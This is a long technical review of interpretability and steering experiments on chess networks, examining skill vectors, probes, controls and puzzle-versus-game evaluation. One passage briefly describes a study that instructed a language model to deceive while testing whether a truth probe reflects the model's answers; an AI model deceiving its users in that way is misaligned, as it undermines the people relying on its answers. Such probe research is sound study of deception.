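The SAE vectors probably failed, according to Davis and colleagues, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations with few active features, and nothing in its training requires those features to match individual pieces and squares. Their probes on SAE features read the board with at most 88% accuracy, compared with 95% for probes on the original activations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, had already proposed using chess and Othello models to judge SAEs, because the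 features can be checked against the known contents of the board. Jiao and colleagues did steer a chess network, Maia-2, with SAE features, although they amplified features related to chess concepts and did not try to remove a piece. Davis and colleagues also used only one strength, 0.5, and a different one might have suited the SAE vectors better.

The best strength also depends on how far the game has gone. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, erased pieces during the first 25 moves of 500 games, trying strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They express strength as a multiple of the length of the normalised activation, and found that the best value at move x was close to

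H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at x = 1, 0.39 at x = 2 and 0.30 by x = 5, so nearly all the change happens in the first few moves. After the opening move, a well-chosen strength put about 92% of the probability on legal tokens, but only a narrow range of strengths worked, and that range shrank as the game went on. The paper suggests that each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream, so a smaller edit is enough, and that later positions carry finer information, which a large edit can overwrite.

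This finding makes results at a fixed strength harder to compare, because a strength chosen on early positions may be too high for later ones. The resulting drop in legal moves would look like a fault in the vector. Excess strength may also explain part of the difference between the 92% here and the 88.8% in the later experiment, which used a strength of 0.5 on positions where the formula mostly gives about 0.3.

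### Building a skill vector

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal after a piece is removed, so a board edit can be graded against them. Karvonen had to grade the skill edit with games against an engine, because the rules don't define a correct result for it.

The Lichess records include the players' ratings, but Karvonen did not give them to the models. A linear probe on the 16-layer model still distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, while a probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%. Estimating a player's strength presumably helps the model predict the next move, since strong and weak players choose different moves.

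To build the skill vector, Karvonen ran the model on 2,000 games by highly rated players and 2,000 by low-rated ones. At each layer, the vector is the average activation over turns 25 to 35 in the first group minus the average over the same turns in the second. Although the vector came from the middle of the game, Karvonen applied it at every character from the first move onwards.

The models then played Stockfish 16 at level 0, the weakest of its 21 levels. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the score in each condition, over 5,000 games:

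| Model and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In all four cases, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. For the 16-layer model, the gain from adding it was equivalent to about 23 Elo in games from the standard starting position and 232 in games that began with random moves.

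The large drops after subtraction are weaker evidence about skill than they appear, since there are many ways to make a network play badly. In the 16-layer model, subtraction was also a larger disturbance overall, because Karvonen subtracted the vector at nearly all layers but added it at only the last few, with the same strength at each layer. Requiring at least 98% of moves to remain legal rules out a complete breakdown, but it still allows ten times as many illegal moves as the unedited model made.

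Karvonen also made a skill vector from the probe, by subtracting its low-skill direction from its high-skill direction. In games that began with random moves, adding this vector raised the 16-layer model's score to 42.2%, almost the same as the 43.2% from averaged activations. The 8-layer model scored 24.7% with the probe's vector and 31.3% with the averaged one. In games from the standard start, subtracting the probe's vector lowered the scores further than subtracting the averaged one, to 7.9% and 3.8%.

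### Did the vector restore suppressed ability?

The unedited 16-layer model scores 69.6% from the standard start but only 16.7% after 20 random moves. It may play by recalling familiar patterns, which unfamiliar positions do not contain. Karvonen proposes instead that the model's task is to continue a game record as its players would, and people who open with 20 random moves are probably weak. A good predictor should therefore produce weak moves, even if it could produce better ones.

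To test this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games that began with random moves, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. This fits the explanation, but the probe could output only two labels and was trained on ordinary games between turns 25 and 35. It might label a strange position "low skill" because the position is strange, whether or not the model uses an estimate of the players' strength to choose its move.

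The win rates provide better evidence. From the standard start, the 16-layer model wins 20 percentage points more often than the 8-layer model. When games begin after random moves, the two are almost level, at 16.7% and 15.7%. We would expect this if both models were imitating the same kind of weak player, whatever their own ability. Adding the skill vector raises their win rates to 43.2% and 31.3%, which widens the gap again. Subtracting it pushes both below 6%, so the unedited models are not close merely because their win rates cannot go any lower.

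The small gains from the standard starting position are also consistent with this explanation. The average rating in the training games is 1690, which Karvonen judges to be higher than the models' own strength. So in an ordinary game, a model already predicts the moves of players at least as good as itself, and steering has little suppressed ability to restore.

Random opening moves also create lopsided positions, in which one side can win almost regardless of skill. If sides were chosen fairly, these positions would pull scores towards 50%, so they cannot by themselves explain the larger model's drop from 69.6% to 16.7%. They also cannot explain the gain from the vector if the steered and unsteered models faced similar starting positions.

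The vector recovers only part of the loss, 26.5 of 52.9 points (50%) in the 16-layer model and 46% in the 8-layer model. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the experiment, Karvonen leaves open whether a better intervention could recover the rest or whether the models really play unfamiliar positions less well. Both may be true. One way to find out would be to measure how accurately the board probes read positions after random moves. If the model's internal board were often wrong in those positions, a vector that changed only the predicted strength of the players could not correct it.

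The vector could also have helped for a reason other than a change in estimated skill. It probably includes differences between the positions that strong and weak players reach, so adding it might make the activations resemble those from an orderly game, which would help most after a disorderly start. Karvonen's results do not distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the models could play better after random moves than they did without the vector.

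### How far to trust the win rates

Karvonen reports only the best of the settings tried, so the 2.7-point gain in games from the standard starting position may be partly luck. Luck cannot explain the 26.5-point gain in games that start after random moves, and a second vector built by a different method almost reproduced it. Karvonen also says the interventions worked across a range of settings.

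The opponent, level 0, was also weak. Frisoni and colleagues rate it at about 1320, compared with about 2204 for level 5. Level 0 is weak because it makes deliberate mistakes, so extra thinking time helps it little. When Karvonen had it play itself, a side with 0.1 seconds per move scored 51% against an equally fast opponent and 45% against one with 10 seconds. Karvonen tested the unedited models against several levels but the steered ones only against level 0, so the gain from steering against a steadier opponent is unknown.

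Karvonen ended games at turn 90, because the models can read at most 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns, and gave the win to any side more than 100 centipawns ahead. An advantage of little more than a pawn is often not enough for a weak player to win, so this rule probably counts some games as wins that the model would have drawn or lost. Although the same rule applied with and without the vector, a vector that led the model to more small advantages at turn 90 would raise the model's score even if it made the model no better at finishing games.

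Karvonen reports no comparison with a random vector for the skill experiments, and Davis and colleagues' control cannot substitute for one because it concerns board edits in a different model. The reversed vector is a partial control. Adding the vector raises the score and subtracting it lowers it, so the result depends on direction. But the layers and strengths differed between the two, and most disturbances would probably lower the score, so the reversal provides little evidence of how unusual the improvement is. Repeating the random-start games with many random vectors, tuned in the same way as the skill vector, would show how often an arbitrary disturbance improves a model's weak play.

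A vector for a related property, such as how many pieces remain at turn 25, would be a stricter control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* includes such a control for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. Moving the activations along a direction for pins changed the network's evaluations, but a test with a placebo direction for a broader concept gave reason to doubt that the change was specific to pins.

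## Weak play from a model that still recognises the threats

Karvonen could not determine whether the skill vector had released suppressed ability, partly because the model in that study had to infer the players' strength from their moves. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as input, so a researcher can request weak and strong play in the same position, with the same weights, and compare the activations.

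### A rating as an input

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained the Maia-2 network on 169 million Lichess games to predict the move that a person of a given rating would play, mistakes included. Its inputs are the board and each player's rating category, one of 11 from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Changing the rating of the player to move altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. Jiao and colleagues always put both players in the same category.

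The network uses the rating only after a convolutional encoder has turned the board into eight tokens of 1,024 numbers each. Two transformer blocks then process these tokens, and in each block the rating changes which tokens the attention draws on. The network averages the resulting tokens, and a linear output layer, which is the same for all ratings, converts the average into a score for every move.

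Jiao and colleagues compare two explanations for the weak play at low ratings. Suppose Maia-2 leaves its bishop where a pawn can take it. The first explanation is that the activations contain less reliable information about the threat than they do at a high rating. The second is that the information is equally reliable but influences the choice of move differently.

### Positions, concepts and probes

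To compare the two, Jiao and colleagues looked for positions in which Maia-2's prediction changes from a poor move to the engine's best move as the rating rises and stays there. They found 2.28 million and kept the 1.15 million in which the move at the lowest rating was a blunder.

They then labelled positions with 172 yes-or-no concepts, using fixed rules that use only the current board. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover the safety of kings and queens, forks and pins, and features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the low-rating move fails to address at least one concept that the high-rating move addresses.

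For each concept, rating and transformer block, Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating still averaged about 93% on activations from the lowest, so the activations change a little with the rating but encode most of the concept information in the same way.

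This is evidence against the first hypothesis for these 172 concepts, although the architecture makes the result less surprising. The encoder processes the board before the rating enters, and the residual stream carries the encoder's output forward. A probe would lose the information about the bishop only if the two blocks overwrote it.

Concepts that require more calculation may behave differently. Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a position, and these probes did better at higher ratings. Probes for simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, did about equally well at all ratings. So the first hypothesis may be right about judging who stands better, even if it is wrong about recognising a threatened bishop. Jiao and colleagues excluded concepts that depend on search and left multi-move planning to future work.

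### Amplified features and retrained output layers

If the information is present at low ratings, an intervention might help the network use it better. Jiao and colleagues tried two interventions on the 71 concepts for which they had at least 500 suitable positions.

One was activation steering, for which they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the output of the second block's feed-forward layer. They ranked the features by how well each separated positions with a concept from positions without it. During a run, they multiplied the activations of up to 20 top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20, then put the rebuilt output back into the network.

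The other intervention changed the network's weights, so it was not steering. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the weights. They trained a separate copy for each concept to predict the best move from the activations at all 11 ratings. This tests whether a linear layer can find the best move from low-rating activations, not whether changing those activations improves play.

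| Grade | No intervention | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moves, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best moves, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Centipawn loss | 225 | 207 | 161 | 62 |
| Blunder rate | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Ignore rate | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

The last three rows are averages over all the ratings at which Maia-2 originally chose the wrong move in a given position, not just the lowest band. The ignore rate is the share of moves that fail to address the concept, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece.

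Amplifying the concept features improved every grade, and retraining improved them much more. Neither intervention weakened play at high ratings while improving it at low ones.

Steering could have improved the moves by strengthening the network's representation of the concepts, which would fit the first hypothesis better. Jiao and colleagues checked this by applying the original probes to the steered activations. Average accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 0.98. This narrowly met their criterion for practical equivalence, a change of less than one point. But if these 71 concepts started near the overall average of 96%, the rise removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. Steering seems to have made the concepts slightly easier for the probes to detect, though this may not explain the better moves.

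### When one verifier both selects and grades

Jiao and colleagues used Stockfish both to help choose the positions and to grade the moves in them. Because of how they selected the positions, Maia-2 finds the best move in none of them at the lowest rating and in all of them at the highest. The band below 1200 contains the lowest two rating categories, so its average of 14.4% combines 0% in the lowest with about 29% in the next. These baselines are weak evidence of how well Maia-2 plays in general.

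*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls an analysis circular when the rule for selecting the data biases the test towards the hypothesis. In one example, researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment. Afterwards, the quiet neurons appear more active and the active ones quieter, which could happen even if the data were pure noise.

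Maia-2 gives the same answer each time, so repeating the measurement would not produce such a shift, but a random disturbance could. Suppose the disturbance changes the move in 10% of positions and, where the original move was wrong, a third of the changes land on the best move. Accuracy would rise from 0% to about 3% at the lowest rating and fall from 100% to 90% at the highest. The gap between weak and strong play would shrink even though the network had not made better use of any knowledge.

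Held-out positions do not remove this effect, because they passed the same filter. A control intervention on the same positions is more informative. Random features produced only a small gain in the lowest band. If random and concept features disturbed the network equally, the filter would explain little of the gain from concept features.

Most random choices from the SAE's 16,384 features would probably change little apart from the error the SAE introduces when it rebuilds the activations. Few features are active at a time, and multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero. A better control would amplify features that are unrelated to the concept but just as active in the same positions.

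The concept labels create a second overlap. Jiao and colleagues used them to choose the features, to calculate the ignore rate and to select positions in which the best move addresses the concept and the lowest-rating move does not. Every switch to the best move therefore lowers the ignore rate. Steering reduced the ignore rate by 48%. Stockfish's grades, which do not use the labels, improved less, with the blunder rate falling by 39% and the centipawn loss by 28%. This may be because the steered network often responds to a threat without finding the best response.

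Jiao and colleagues tuned the steering separately for every concept and almost every rating. In all the tuning and test positions, responding to the concept was correct. A vector that made the network rescue its bishop whenever it could would do well on these positions, but it would fail where the player should ignore the threat and give checkmate. Testing on positions of the second kind would show whether steering improves judgement or only makes the network more responsive to threats.

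The selection also limits the result. Maia-2 solves all of these positions when set to a high rating, so the experiment cannot measure how often its mistakes come from missing knowledge. In Tang and colleagues' sample, the prediction changed from a suboptimal to an optimal move in only about 22% of positions. Jiao and colleagues also do not claim that language models underperform by the same mechanism.

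### What a retrained output layer can recover

The 82.8% from retraining looks like the best evidence for the second hypothesis. A linear layer can only reweight what the activations contain, so Jiao and colleagues argue that the better decisions were already available at low ratings. They tested two other explanations.

Jiao and colleagues trained new layers on activations from the highest rating only, to test whether the retrained layers had adapted to the low-rating activations they were trained on. The new layers still found the best move in 80.0% of cases in the lowest band, which makes that explanation unlikely. The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original layer on positions involving other concepts, which is evidence against a general improvement at chess.

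A third explanation could survive both tests. One concept, for example, is that an enemy piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. In every training position for this concept, the best move addresses it by capturing on e4. A retrained layer could therefore score well partly by favouring captures on e4, whatever the activations contain. It could learn to do this from high-rating activations alone, and it would then perform worse on other concepts. At least 27 of the 71 concepts must concern single squares, because only 44 of the original 172 do not.

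Retraining the output layer on activations from an untrained network, as Karvonen did with board probes, would show how much such habits contribute. If that layer also did well, the 82.8% would be weaker evidence that Maia-2 had retained the relevant knowledge.

The retrained layer is in effect a probe for the best move, and the network may not use the information a probe can read. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads the truth of factual statements from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to deceive and removed groups of SAE features while it answered "True" or "False". Removing features important to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features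 flipped 1%.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in image networks that count objects. Probes recovered little information about the count from certain middle-layer activations, but patching those activations changed the answer.

Maia-2 might rely on something correlated with the concepts that the probes read, rather than on the concepts themselves. The steering experiment is better evidence that it uses the concepts, because amplifying their features changed its moves. A more direct test of the second hypothesis would remove a concept's features at each rating and measure the effect on the move's score. If the network uses the concept more at high ratings, the effect should be larger there.

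### Deeper attention at higher ratings

Litman (2026) ran a test of this kind on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. The test used Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2 described in *Chessformer*, in a version with 8 layers of 16 heads. Maia-3 attaches the players' ratings to all 64 square tokens at the input, so the ratings can influence every layer.

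At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed each head's output in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of these effects is

depth = sum of (layer number × size of effect) / sum of (size of effect)

where the sums run over all 128 heads and the layers have numbers from 0 to 7.

The moves were forks of the king and queen, which Litman found by applying fixed rules to Lichess games. For the main comparison, Litman kept only positions in which the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating, whereas Jiao and colleagues had kept positions in which the choice changed. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

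The average depth can increase without the early layers mattering less in absolute terms. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect on forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. They accounted for little of the total at the lowest rating and 30% at 2500. As a simplified example, suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 6 has an effect of 0.1. The average depth is 2.6. If the second head's effect grows to 0.6, the average becomes 4.0, even though the first head's effect hasn't changed.

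Greater confidence in good moves at high ratings cannot explain the whole shift. Litman found that moves that lose a piece outright became much less likely as the rating rose, but the average depth of the effects on their scores still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Litman also measured the shift without removing heads, by reading a fork's score from intermediate layers. At higher ratings, the score reached 75% of its final value later in the network.

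This experiment did not use an engine to grade the moves, so it avoids selecting and grading with the same verifier. But it also cannot show that the later heads make Maia-3 play better, because the preferred move in the main comparison was the same at every rating.

In both studies, the requested rating changes how the network processes a position while its weights stay fixed. The steady early head also resembles Maia-2's stable concepts. But the later heads could support either hypothesis. One of them appears to attend from a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it. If this computation is weak at low ratings, the activations at those ratings may contain less information about available forks, as the first hypothesis predicts.

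Jiao and colleagues' probes would not have detected such a loss, because their knight-fork concept is true only when a knight already attacks two valuable pieces, not when it could do so on its next move. Their range of ratings may also have hidden part of the change, since Maia-2 treats all ratings below 1100 as one category and roughly half to two-thirds of Litman's shift occurred between 700 and 1100.

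The second hypothesis is therefore more convincing for facts already visible on the board than for possibilities that the network must work out. Probes trained on Maia-3's activations at each rating to detect whether a fork is available next move would help distinguish the two hypotheses. If their accuracy fell at low ratings, weak play would partly reflect missing information. If it stayed level, Litman's later heads would be more likely to affect how the network uses the fork than whether the network represents it.

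## More puzzles solved, but not necessarily more games won

Maia-2 was trained to imitate players of a given rating, so at a low rating its training rewards weak moves. Leela's policy network has no rating setting and learned to choose strong moves. On some chess puzzles, though, it ranks the winning move first at an intermediate layer and then ranks another move higher at the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek steered the network to play more of these winning moves. It solved more puzzles, but it would not necessarily win more games.

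### How the network looks ahead

The network sees one position and does no search, so any work on future moves must happen within its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues' patching experiment showed that information stored on the landing square of the player's next move affects the choice of the current move. They also found one route this information takes. Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that sets how much each square draws on every other square, and one head in layer 12 often moves information from the next move's landing square to the current move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller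 effect.

To get puzzles where look-ahead is likely, Jenner and colleagues kept only those that Leela's network solves and a smaller version of it does not, about 22,500 of 900,000. This filter favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines of play and identified more heads of this kind.

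Some readers doubt that "look-ahead" is the right word. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that the network may have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Its activations would then contain the later rook move even though the network hadn't calculated it. Another participant sees a continuous range between pattern recognition and look-ahead, since a network can learn such a pattern for particular squares or in increasingly general forms. Steering doesn't depend on which description is right, because it only requires a solution to be present before the output.

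### Reading a move from every layer

To find such solutions, Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The standard method, the logit lens, sends the activations from that layer straight to the output stage. Leela's network complicates this because it rescales the residual stream after every block. The researchers therefore kept the rescaling in the remaining layers but zeroed out what those layers would add. The output stage then converts the result into a probability for each legal move.

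These early moves are real chess moves of increasing quality. In a tournament between the readouts, the rating rose from 351 Elo at the input to 993 at layer 5, 1117 at layer 11 and 1670 at layer 13. The full network, which ends with layer 14, reached 2268. The top-ranked move often changes between layers, even in puzzles that the network solves. In one of them, a winning knight sacrifice leads at layer 6, falls behind a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10 and behind a rook move at layer 12, and finishes with 87.5%.

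Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" when the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the output, though "overridden" describes it better. They found 8,648 such puzzles in the Lichess collection by applying Jenner and colleagues' difficulty filters and requiring that, once the first move was played, the network give each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%. The network could therefore finish these combinations but did not start them. The same filters yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

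Of the overridden solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 45.6% end in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one, such as a small improvement in a piece's position. The network still solves 63.4% of these puzzles after the last attention block, so the override must happen in the last feed-forward block.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found similar but somewhat smaller effects. In 2,068 puzzles, patching showed evidence of look-ahead, and the correct move still led at layer 13. When they set the single weight in layer 12 to zero, the correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed all the head's other weights. Disabling a second head's weight as well raised the figure to 44.4%. They conclude that look-ahead works normally and that something later overrides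 it. The percentages are lower bounds on how often the correct move's lead depends on look-ahead, since the information may take other routes. But in some puzzles, an intermediate layer may rank the correct move first for a simpler reason, such as a general tendency to favor checks.

The network's second output predicts the game's result. Before the correct move is played, it gives an average winning chance of 21.6% in the overridden puzzles and 63.0% in the solved ones. After the correct move, the average for the overridden puzzles rises to 75.6%. The low initial prediction does not necessarily mean that the network had missed the win. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this output was trained on games in which the network itself guided the play, so a low prediction is consistent with the network being unlikely to play the winning move.

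### Steering against caution

What do the late layers prefer to a winning sacrifice? To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed definitions from Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that evaluates positions by adding up handwritten terms. Some of these terms measure the safety of each king and the threats against each side's pieces. For a term c and a legal move m, the change is

Δc(m) = c(position after m) − c(position before m)

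and a layer's concept preference is the average change, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

preference = sum over all legal moves of probability(m) × Δc(m)

Suppose an attacking move raises the player's threats by 60 centipawns and a quiet move raises them by 5. If a layer gives the attack a probability of 30% and the quiet move 70%, its preference for this term is 21.5. If the next layer changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%, its preference is 10.5.

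Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers gave more weight to making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the overrides to these "safety priors", where "safety" means cautious chess, not AI safety.

Sandmann and colleagues compute their steering vector from a gradient rather than from two sets of examples. The gradient measures how much the network's final concept preference changes when each number in a chosen layer's activations rises slightly. They average it over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, then add the resulting direction at every square. A negative strength should reduce the network's preference for the concept. The direction came from ordinary games, so it did not depend on the puzzles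 later used to grade it. The best strength turned out to be −0.5, a change half as long as a typical activation. A gradient predicts only the effect of small changes, so the effect of one this large had to be tested.

The best vector, applied at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate on held-out puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. When Sandmann and colleagues used the random splits to choose the concept, layer and strength together, the solve rate still averaged 92.3%, so the search over settings hardly inflated the result. Three of the four caution-related concepts also did much better than the 50 random vectors at every layer.

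On 10,000 puzzles, steering with the strength fixed at −0.5 solved 519 that the network had failed and failed 129 that the network had solved. By the formula for paired tests, the net gain of 390 is about 15 standard errors. The same setting solved 71.7% of the separate collection of overridden puzzles, but the network had failed every puzzle in that collection, so steering could not make the result worse. The first comparison counts losses as well as gains, though only on puzzles.

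### Did the vector only remove an override?

Among the 10,000 puzzles, steering solved 62.4% of those where an earlier layer had found the solution but later layers overrode it. It also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gains were overridden solutions and about 240 were not. Removing an override can explain only the first group, so nearly half of the improvement needs a broader explanation.

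Some of the 240 may be overrides that the readout missed. A layer gets credit only if it finds every move in the solution, so the readout would miss a puzzle where one layer found the first move and another found the second. The correct move may also have been a close second in every layer. Miłosz and colleagues found that a larger Leela network ranked the solution second in 71% of the positions where it chose a wrong move. A modest change in move probabilities could put many such moves first, whether or not an earlier layer had ranked them first. This might also explain part of the higher success rate on overridden puzzles, if their solutions tend to have more probability left at the output. Comparing overridden and never-solved puzzles with the same output probability for the correct move would test this.

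The vector may simply make the network more likely to play captures, checks and sacrifices. The solution starts with one of these moves in 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, so a network that favoured them would score well without any better judgement. Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each of 31 Stockfish concepts is tied to particular types of move. Concepts with stronger ties tended to recover more overridden puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.45). However, three of the four caution-related concepts steered better than their ties to move types predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation of the other concepts. Move types therefore seem to explain part of the effect. A comparison with a vector built only from a preference for captures and checks would test this more directly.

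Steering at layer 2 provides better evidence for the override. With a vector towards exposing the opponent's king, the network solved 92.1% of the puzzles, though it failed 186 that it had previously solved. In the overridden puzzles that it recovered, the readouts changed little through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the correct move's gain in log odds arose in the last layer. If the vector had mainly helped the network find new attacks, the improvement should have appeared in earlier layers. The vector seems to weaken the last layer's bias towards cautious moves, which would restore moves that had ranked first before that layer and also raise others that had ranked close behind.

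### A related direction with a larger effect

Random vectors are a weak control, and *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows what they can fail to detect. The paper studies absolute pins in Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network. A piece is absolutely pinned when it may not move because doing so would expose its own king. A linear probe recognised pins much better than several baselines, including a probe on an untrained network. Shifting the activations along the difference between their averages with and without a pin changed the network's evaluations. These results would usually count as good evidence that the network uses a representation of pins.

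The study then tested a "placebo" direction for a broader pattern, a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen. A push of the same size changed the evaluations more along the placebo direction than along the pin direction. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so overlap between them cannot explain the result. The network may still use the pin direction, but the effect of pushing along it is no longer good evidence that pins in particular matter.

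The choice of grade caused a second problem. Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move as one of many narrow ranges, and it plays the move with the highest estimate. Steering often changed the range but rarely the recommended move. For example, if steering lowers estimates of 62%, 55% and 40% by five points each, the network still plays the same move. A researcher would then report a large effect if they graded the estimates, but none if they graded the moves.

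*Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) describes a similar correction for Maia-3. The team had used causal tests to identify an attention head as a detector of knight forks, but more carefully designed tests showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

Sandmann and colleagues' experiment is stronger on both points. A network solves a puzzle only by choosing the right moves, so a change in evaluation alone doesn't raise the solve rate. They also steered with all the other Stockfish concepts, and many of those improved the solve rate too, but by less and at fewer layers. Within the caution-related group, the vector for the network's own king safety peaked at 90.9%, while the other three reached 91.8% to 92.4%. Of the concepts tested, caution best describes the effect, though one outside Stockfish's list might fit better.

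### One position in detail

One position shows how an intervention can produce the right move for a doubtful reason. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the larger Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned. They trained sparse approximations of its attention and feed-forward blocks. Like an SAE, these approximations split the computation into features that a researcher can switch off one at a time.

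In their example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7. Lin and colleagues then switched off a feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, which has no obvious part in the mate:

| Move | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
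| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

Removing the pawn from the board itself had almost the same effect and raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Most of the change came from the rival moves. Their scores, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities, fell by 3.1 and 4.2, while the score of the checkmate rose by only 1.5.

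Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overvalues White's defences. The pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3, and they think that without it the network treats the queen as exposed and is more likely to move it. In support, a feature linked to queen exchanges lost 37% of its activation. But when they steered against that feature directly, the probability of checkmate rose by only 3.6 of the 62 percentage points to be explained. The capture on d7 also moves the queen, yet its probability fell almost to zero. The move the network originally ranked highest was a capture with check, which is not a quiet move, so this may not be the kind of caution that Sandmann and colleagues describe.

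A rule checker can confirm that the network's new top move is checkmate, but not that the intervention repaired anything, because the network chose the move after losing track of one of its own pawns. Losing track of a pawn would presumably make it play worse in most positions.

### Was the override a mistake?

Leela's network learned from self-play games, not puzzles. Before each move in these games, a search guided by the network explored many continuations, and the network was trained to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received. If the search itself favored quiet moves in the overridden puzzles, the network's preference for them would be consistent with its training.

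Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on all 8,648 puzzles with the original training settings. The correct move received 93.1% of the search's visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of cases, layer 13's probabilities were closer than the final output's to the search's visit distribution, which is the target in training. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution, so the override is an error by the standard of the network's own training.

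The last layer is still valuable. The final output is closer to the target on about 93% of the puzzles that the network solves. Reading the move from layer 13 finds the right first move in 43.7% of the overridden puzzles but misses it in 23.3% of the solved ones. In the tournament, that readout was rated about 600 Elo below the full network. Steering changes the network much less than removing the last layer does, but it weakens a preference that may be useful in most positions.

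The error also matters less when Leela plays with search, as it normally does. The full engine finds the correct first move in 53.7% of the overridden puzzles when limited to 8 positions and in 99.1% when limited to 2,048. Any benefit from steering would therefore be greatest with little or no search.

### The missing games

Sandmann and colleagues report no games played by the steered network, either in the main text of their paper or in the appendices. They ran tournaments for the readout from each layer and put the readouts on Lichess as bots, but always without steering, so the vector's effect on playing strength is unknown.

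Puzzle results are a poor guide to how many games a player will win because puzzles are an unusual sample of positions. Every puzzle has a winning line, and all the alternatives are clearly worse, so a player who assumes that a sacrifice works will often be right. In an ordinary position there may be no winning line, and a sacrifice usually just loses the piece. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this, describing puzzles as adversarial by construction and the network's caution as a sensible habit for the games it trained on.

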